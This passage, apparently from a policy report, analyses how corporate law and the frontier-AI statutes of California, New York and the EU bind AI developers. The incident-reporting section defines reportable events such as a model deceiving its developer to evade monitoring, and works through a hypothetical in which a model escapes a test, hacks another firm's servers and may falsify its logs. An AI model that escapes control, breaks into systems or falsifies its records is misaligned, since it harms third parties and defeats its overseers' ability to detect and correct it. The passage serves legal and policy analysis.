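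In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. In 2023 the court held, in a case about McDonald's, that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

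Blue Bell's failings suggest that a frontier developer whose main risk is a dangerous model should put named directors in charge of model risk and have the board discuss it on a fixed schedule, preferably also before major releases. Managers should have to tell the board about failed safety tests, serious incidents and any time they overruled the safety staff. If a board first learned from the news that its model had broken into another company's systems, it would look a lot like Blue Bell's. But directors who received the warnings, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably have met their duty of oversight, which *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) describes as a duty that "requires attention without specifying conclusions".

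The duty less clearly covers dangers that break no law. The successful cases mostly involve heavily regulated products, and in 2009 a Delaware court refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the risks of subprime mortgages. Gadinis argues that civil verdicts can fill the gap. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. These sums are tiny for such companies, but Gadinis argues that a board can no longer dismiss harm to users as an ordinary business risk. Safety statutes should help more, since they give the board specific legal duties to monitor. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) similarly argues that the AI Act, though it does not regulate boards directly, creates expectations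 of oversight and record-keeping that could make European judges less deferential to boards.

Even a successful oversight suit does little for the people the company has hurt, because a stockholder brings it on the corporation's behalf and the corporation keeps the money. The stockholder who sued over Blue Bell complained of financial losses, and the families of the dead had to bring separate claims.

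### The public benefit corporation

Delaware also allows public benefit corporations, or PBCs, which are for-profit companies that name in their charters one or more public benefits to pursue besides profit. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. It doesn't set how much weight each should get. Fried and Reiter observe that directors could weight the three equally or give profit only 20%. By the same logic, they could give profit most of the weight.

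Section 365 also makes the directors' choice very hard to challenge. If the directors are informed and disinterested, a balancing decision satisfies their duties unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with a fortune in stock can normally vote for the profitable option and keep this protection.

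In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery gave its first written ruling on what PBC directors owe when control of a company changes hands. MPower Financing, a student lender, was short of cash, and a committee of its directors accepted a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued under *Revlon*. The court held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price to the exclusion of everything else, because they have to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026) says they "can and must" do so. The judge dismissed the case because the stockholders had conceded that the committee was independent and had not challenged how it weighed the other interests.

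The ruling matters for AI developers because ordinary corporate law constrains a board with a mission most when the company is being sold. But the MPower plaintiffs were investors who thought they had received too little. No case like this has yet tested the opposite complaint, that the directors gave the public too little, and Greco and Guarnera note that the judge left open how closely a court might examine the balance directors strike.

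Anyone bringing that complaint would first need information. Under section 366, a PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. The public has no right to see the report unless the company's charter or bylaws provide for it.

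Section 367 allows only stockholders to sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock. If the same company were listed, they would need $2 million.

Members of the public can't sue. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects that person. The reason is probably practical, since a frontier model affects so many people that almost anyone could otherwise sue the board. But this leaves investors to defend the public's share of the balance, and they have the least financial reason to do so.

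### A charity in control

A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. If it controls a for-profit company, as OpenAI's foundation does, the directors must use that control to serve the nonprofit's purpose. They may want the company to make money, but only to further that purpose.

The state attorney general enforces a nonprofit's charitable purpose on behalf of the public. Usually only the attorney general and the nonprofit's own directors can sue, and Delaware does not let donors do so, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. An attorney general can go to court over misused assets or object to a restructuring. This is a stronger check than anything in the PBC statute, because the enforcer is a public official who doesn't need to own any stock. But attorneys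 general can choose whether to act, and their small staffs supervise many thousands of charities. Citizens who think an attorney general is neglecting a case generally can't force the office to pursue it.

Attorneys general can also obtain more specific promises. Before OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on a charter rule requiring its directors to consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security issues.

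### A bill that would cut profit by five percent

Suppose a developer expects to make $4 billion a year, and a proposed safety law would cost it $200 million a year, or 5%. Its directors believe the law would reduce the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. If the company bore the whole cost of an accident, the law would save it an average of $200 million a year, as much as the law would cost. If people outside the company bore three-quarters of the cost of an accident, the law would save the company only $50 million a year, and the directors would need another reason to support it.

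An ordinary corporation may still back the bill. Its directors could decide that the law would keep customers' trust, help to recruit researchers or prevent a harsher law, and no judge would check whether these benefits add up to the missing $150 million. A 1969 Delaware case is a loose precedent for the figure of 5%. The court upheld a large corporate gift to charity, using as a guide the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, then 5% of income. The board would take a risk only if it recorded that it supported the law despite expecting it to leave stockholders worse off even in the long run. A stockholder could then cite *eBay v. Newmark*, but would struggle to prove damages, because the legislature would have imposed the cost and might have done so without the company's help.

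The directors of a PBC can be more candid. They may record that the bill will cost stockholders money and that its value to the public justifies this. They may also oppose the bill because they think it badly drafted or too expensive. Either way, they must consider all three interests. If the minutes showed that they had discussed only profit, a large enough group of stockholders could argue that they had failed in this duty, though the stockholders might not want to.

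Suppose a charity controls the PBC, and the charity's purpose is to make AI safe for humanity. If the charity's directors conclude that the bill would serve this purpose, they cannot block it just to protect the investors' 5%. They can oppose it if they honestly believe it would do harm, for example by handing the lead to a less careful rival. Federal tax law also bars most charities from making lobbying a substantial part of their work, so the charity would probably leave the campaigning to the company.

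| | May | Must | May not | Who could challenge the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Back or oppose the bill for any plausible business reason | Decide in good faith and on adequate information | Plan to break the law once it passes | Stockholders, with little chance of success |
| Public benefit corporation | Back it openly at stockholders' expense, or oppose it | Balance profit, affected people and the stated benefit | Leave any of these out, or plan to break the law | Stockholders who meet the ownership threshold |
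| Company under a nonprofit | Back it, or oppose it as bad for the mission | Use the nonprofit's control to serve its purpose | Put investors' returns above that purpose, or plan to break the law | The attorney general or a director of the nonprofit; for the company's own board, its stockholders |

None of the three forms automatically requires a board to support the bill. A developer that opposes a safety law therefore can't fairly blame its duty to stockholders, and the directors of one that supports it deserve some credit for that choice.

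### Whether these forms can hold against investors

A board may be unable to put the public first even when the law allows it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave one explanation in 2017, which they called amoral drift. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company because it plans to run the company irresponsibly. Each small stockholder knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan accept the offer. Boards anticipate this and abandon responsible practices themselves to avoid a takeover.

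*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts this idea to private AI companies, where it sees "superstakeholders" as a greater threat than scattered stockholders. These are employees and suppliers who own equity and whom the company can't do without. OpenAI's nonprofit board didn't answer to investors, but it depended on people with similar financial interests. The company's valuation in sales of employee stock rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. When the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a large stake in its profits, and Altman was back within days.

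The chapter describes its account of that week as partly speculative. Employees might have revolted out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board barely explained itself, and one episode isn't enough evidence to separate these motives from financial ones. But the argument about dependence requires only that enough employees have valuable stock and somewhere else to work, not that all of them are greedy.

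The chapter's remedies are ingenious but not very promising. A developer could give employees more stock if it meets safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and stock that vests in three years won't make anyone careful about a danger ten years away. The developer could also borrow on terms that penalize it for abandoning its mission, if it could find enough lenders willing to accept low returns.

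The main reply, from Fried and Reiter, is that people appointed to protect a mission may do too much as well as too little. Their first example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory by not renewing a local license. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. They think OpenAI's board did the same in 2023, since Altman stayed and several safety-minded researchers eventually left.

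Two cases are limited evidence, and Unilever had other problems in those years that could explain part of its loss in market value. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, Fried and Reiter identify a real weakness, which is that guardians who misjudge their mission are hard to remove. Anthropic's design lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove its trustees. Fried and Reiter think this makes a disaster for investors less likely but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

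The two sides disagree less about what governments should do. Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to count on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily, and add that restraint at one or two developers achieves little if others take the opportunities they give up. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter concludes that citizens who believe AI is a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Strine (2025), who wrote the Blue Bell opinion, likewise stresses that corporate use of AI needs outside regulation and that it is dangerous to let corporations undermine that regulation.

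OpenAI's restructuring gives some support to this view. In December 2024 the company planned to take control away from its nonprofit and leave it as a large stockholder. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, who had power over the nonprofit but no stake in the profits.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. A listing would be a new test of the PBC form, because anyone who owns $2 million of a listed PBC's stock can sue over how its directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's. A charity or a wealthy individual could buy that much stock to argue for the public, but most investors who qualify will have bought it to make money.

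## What statutes now require of frontier developers

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already bind frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027. The two American laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious accidents. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, and it can take a model off the market. None of the three laws requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model.

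| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | All providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
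| What they must publish | A safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | A summary of the training content |
| What they must send officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of ownership every two years | Notice of a model with systemic risk; technical documentation on request |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
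| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | Nothing in the Act; general state law applies | General EU whistleblower law; confidential channel to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |

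### Which developers the laws cover

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

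New York uses the same two thresholds. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one much closer to California's.

In both states, smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A big company hoping to burden startups with fixed costs would gain very little from either law.

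EU law covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market has some duties, whatever its revenue, and providers of models with systemic risk have more. An annotated copy of *Article 55* defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's heavier duties but none of California's. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

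### What developers must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer in California to publish a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what safeguards it then adds. It must also cover the use of outside testers, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risks of models that only the company's own staff use. The major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. The law also requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and the attorney general can sue those that don't.

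The developer still chooses what to promise in its framework, and can weaken it at any time as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law may give developers a reason to be vague. However, California law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework, unless they made the statements in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

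Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check the summaries.

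New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles much the same list of subjects. The larger difference is that New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which for a private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more. Developers must also pay the office's costs. The office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so the law could become stricter without another legislative vote. But legislators dropped a third-party audit requirement that was in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

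The EU requires developers to disclose information mainly to officials and business customers. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

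The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test the models by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, and secure the models against cyberattack. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, includes these duties as they stood at the end of July. The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice of July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and to give the AI Office a report on each model before release. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

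### When a developer must report an accident

Both states require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defined narrowly. It can be any of these:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
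- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

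Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a large developer discovers that an unreleased model has escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into another company's servers. The model copied some customer records before engineers stopped it. Nobody was hurt, and the cleanup cost $2 million.

In California, only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. If the model escaped through a flaw in the test software and did not try to hide it, the developer probably has nothing to report. If the model also falsified its logs, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes this judgment itself and has good reason to prefer the milder reading. If the falsification did show a higher risk, the developer would have until March 16 to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services the date of the incident, why it qualifies, briefly what happened, and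 whether the model was in internal use.

New York would require the same information by March 4 if the developer knew enough on March 1 to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. The developer therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. The codified reporting rule, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a break-in in December 2026 would create no reporting duty in New York.

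In the EU, a developer's obligations depend largely on whether its model counts as being on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when the model is used in processes essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. The Act might therefore cover an unreleased model that already helps run the developer's products, though probably not one used only in laboratory tests.

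If the Act applies, the developer must report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A hack that cost $2 million to clean up might not meet it, although the stolen customer records could raise a question of fundamental rights. The Code is clearer because its signatories have promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which here means by March 6. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

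Congress has passed no general law requiring reports of AI incidents. In October 2026 a White House task force announced that all developers must report incidents immediately (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*), but no statute sets a penalty for developers that don't.

A developer whose model had hacked another company might not have to report it under any AI statute, but some other duties would still apply. If the hack happened during a test that the developer's framework had promised to isolate from the internet, the developer may have violated SB 53. It could not truthfully tell the public that its models had never escaped. It would have to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, normally within three months. If the model had copied customer records, the hacked company might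 also have to tell those customers or a data protection authority.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was much like this example. Brando Benifei, a lead European Parliament negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to that case and similar ones at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

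### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a developer has not reported an incident. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

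If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

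Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made each report. At least once a quarter, they must share these reports with their officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Directors who receive them would find it hard to argue in an oversight suit that they were never told of the concerns.

New York legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, MultiState notes, so employees there also depend on general state law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers many industries, also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Yicai describes a confidential channel that the AI Office has set up for people who work with AI providers, and a separate tool that anyone can use to report a suspected violation.

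### Suing a developer in tort

People harmed by a model can also sue under tort law. In a negligence case, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both leave existing rights to sue in place, but the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations of the act, and only California's attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties.

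The documents these laws require could still help a plaintiff. If a developer published a promise to keep dangerous tests off the internet and then ran one with internet access, a jury might well conclude that it had not taken reasonable care.

The hacked company in the example would face obstacles in suing the developer. Courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so the company would have to argue that the model damaged its property or data. The main federal anti-hacking statute covers intentional access, and the developer did not intend the break-in. New York's law also confirms that a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible, such as the supplier of the faulty test software. Bot Mutiny mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit, which could be an early test of some of these points.

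By December 9, 2026, EU member states must apply a new directive that extends strict product liability to software. People injured by a defective AI product will not have to prove that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not help the hacked company.

### The Federal Trade Commission investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A developer does not have to advertise its model as safe, but if it does, the FTC can ask whether the claim is true.

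The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on September 30 in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public.

On October 14 the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Each was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, a person familiar with the investigation told Curi. The person also said the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but would not say more.

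The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies told customers with what happened during their tests. A deception case might be difficult because the victims of the known break-ins were outside organizations, which may never have relied on the developers' advertising. An unfairness case would require proof of substantial injury to consumers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It typically obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

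States have similar consumer protection laws, which let attorneys general sue AI developers without a statute on frontier models. Curi reports that on October 14 a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's rules on general-purpose models have applied to developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year because the original text of *Article 113* delayed the article on fines. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

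The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright. The Commission can fine a provider that gives misleading answers.

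On September 11 a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office had asked for information on security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests don't settle whether the Act covers those incidents. The Commission would probably have to establish that it does before it could fine anyone over them.

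The EU has also delayed other parts of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, days before the delayed rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and set the date for AI inside regulated products at August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for those purposes. The law did not change when the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models.

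A developer with revenue of $20 billion faces a maximum fine of $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, for one violation in California. Even so, directors of a Delaware company are not allowed to treat the California fine as a cost of doing business.

Much of the evidence about whether developers comply with California's SB 53 is confidential. The state's public records law does not cover incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or whistleblowers' reports under the act. If the attorney general seeks a penalty, the lawsuit will normally be public. Otherwise the main official source will be annual reports, beginning on January 1, 2027, in which the state must publish anonymized information about incidents and whistleblowers' reports. Few incidents in the first report could mean that little went wrong, or that developers decided that what went wrong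 did not qualify as a reportable incident.

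## What interviews and consultation records show

Much of the contact between AI companies and officials is private. Researchers have tried to study it by interviewing people close to the policy process and reading the comments companies file when a government asks for advice. Interviewees can describe private meetings, but they may be wrong about what those meetings achieved. The comments are an exact record, but only of what companies were willing to say in public.

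### What policy experts told researchers

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is a study of industry influence on American AI policy, based mainly on interviews. Its lead author, Kevin Wei, held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a table of ways in which industries influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI.

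| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
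| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and close ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of a body such as a standards committee | 1 |

The experts described several ways companies set the agenda. Companies tell officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, hold workshops on which harms deserve attention, and publish voluntary safety policies that can become the starting point for legislation. Companies also like to argue about technical details. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics far better and can always produce more.

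An expert at a technical research organization said officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. The same expert thought companies have the most influence when officials believe the whole industry agrees. Trade associations help create that impression, and two of the European interviewees said large companies may have more control over the associations' decisions.

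The experts worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The other said developers had not yet commercialized their products, which is no longer true. But the former staffer described something close to raising rivals' costs, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

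Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They named 14 goals for regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in a majority of the interviews. The first step in proving capture is to establish what the public interest required, and even this small group would have struggled to agree on that.

The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a rule. The table Wei showed the experts probably prompted some of their answers, and others may have come from the news. Two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied for the startup Mistral, but Bloomberg had already covered his case. The researchers found the experts through their own searches and contacts, and asked only about harmful influence. They also write that many companies that support regulation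 in public are much less supportive in private, but they cite press reports for this, not the interviews.

### What commenters cite as evidence

The one expert who mentioned information overload pointed to the many comments companies had sent NIST about its AI risk guidelines. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of comments to see who gives regulators evidence and what kind they give.

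Tran and colleagues searched for federal notices about AI and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, then removed duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664.

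The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations. To check its accuracy, they marked 4,813 passages by hand in 101 comments. About four-fifths of what the model extracted was correct, and it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the passages they had marked. They sorted the resulting 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. More than half were websites.

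Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a regression to compare commenters at equal length. In their model, an individual cites two or three sources in a comment of typical length, a business about four, a trade association between six and seven, a government body between eight and nine, and a university or civil society group more than nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving some of the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

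Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, because an earlier study had found this in the food industry. About half of the business comments cited something the company had produced, but the rate did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38, or about 5%, made 55% of the self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

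The researchers found that universities had produced 40% of the research businesses cited, and businesses 16%. This contradicts their statement that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which are papers that have not been through peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues found that businesses documented their claims less than most other groups did. They therefore saw little support for the idea that comments alone are a way to overwhelm an agency with technical material, which Wagner calls information capture.

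Citations, however, are an imperfect measure of the burden Wagner described. Comparing comments of equal length leaves out one of her main concerns, the amount companies send. An agency also has to assess uncited claims, and a developer describing its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite. Wagner was mostly concerned with rules that a court might later strike down, whereas an agency only gathering ideas can ignore much of what it receives.

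The study's title comes from a distinction between honest brokers, who widen officials' choices, and issue advocates, who narrow them. The researchers treat civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources. But the researchers did not record what each comment recommended, and a campaign group can cite many kinds of sources in favor of one policy.

The design also misses private meetings, where a company might say things it would not put in a public file. It leaves out most of the public too, because the researchers dropped short comments, about 80% of which came from individuals. Few of those comments would have contained a citation, but an official may still learn from thousands of short complaints that a policy is unpopular.

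Finally, the researchers could not test whether any of the evidence changed a rule, partly because many of the dockets have not led to one. In the wider research they summarize, early studies of federal rulemaking found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that they did. One of the newest, by Alexander Love, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, especially from well-resourced groups, so a company cited in the explanation of a rule may not have influenced it. Love argues that agencies cite these comments to build a record they can defend in court.

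### Whether governments used the comments

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines what three governments did with the comments they received on AI. In 2024, a US Commerce Department agency requested comments on models whose weights anyone can download. It received 326, about three-quarters of them from individuals. Australia received 510 comments on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on a national AI roadmap, more than half from academics.

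Colombia gave people nine days to comment on the draft roadmap and published the final version six days later. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and used them to refine the document. The two researchers found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Its report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced the report.

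Australia did more, holding roundtables and a virtual town hall and then publishing a response that linked specific concerns to planned action, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. The response addressed suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which could point to at least one result. For the other two, the study shows only that officials did not document their use of the comments, not that they ignored them. But if a government doesn't explain what changed and why, outsiders can't tell whether it listened to citizens, to companies or to neither.

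### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

The largest American consultation on AI policy so far began in February 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that posted the comments, lists 10,068 responses. Individuals sent about 93% of them, according to the think tank IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Most of the individuals' comments were very short and hostile to AI, and around 95% concerned copyright.

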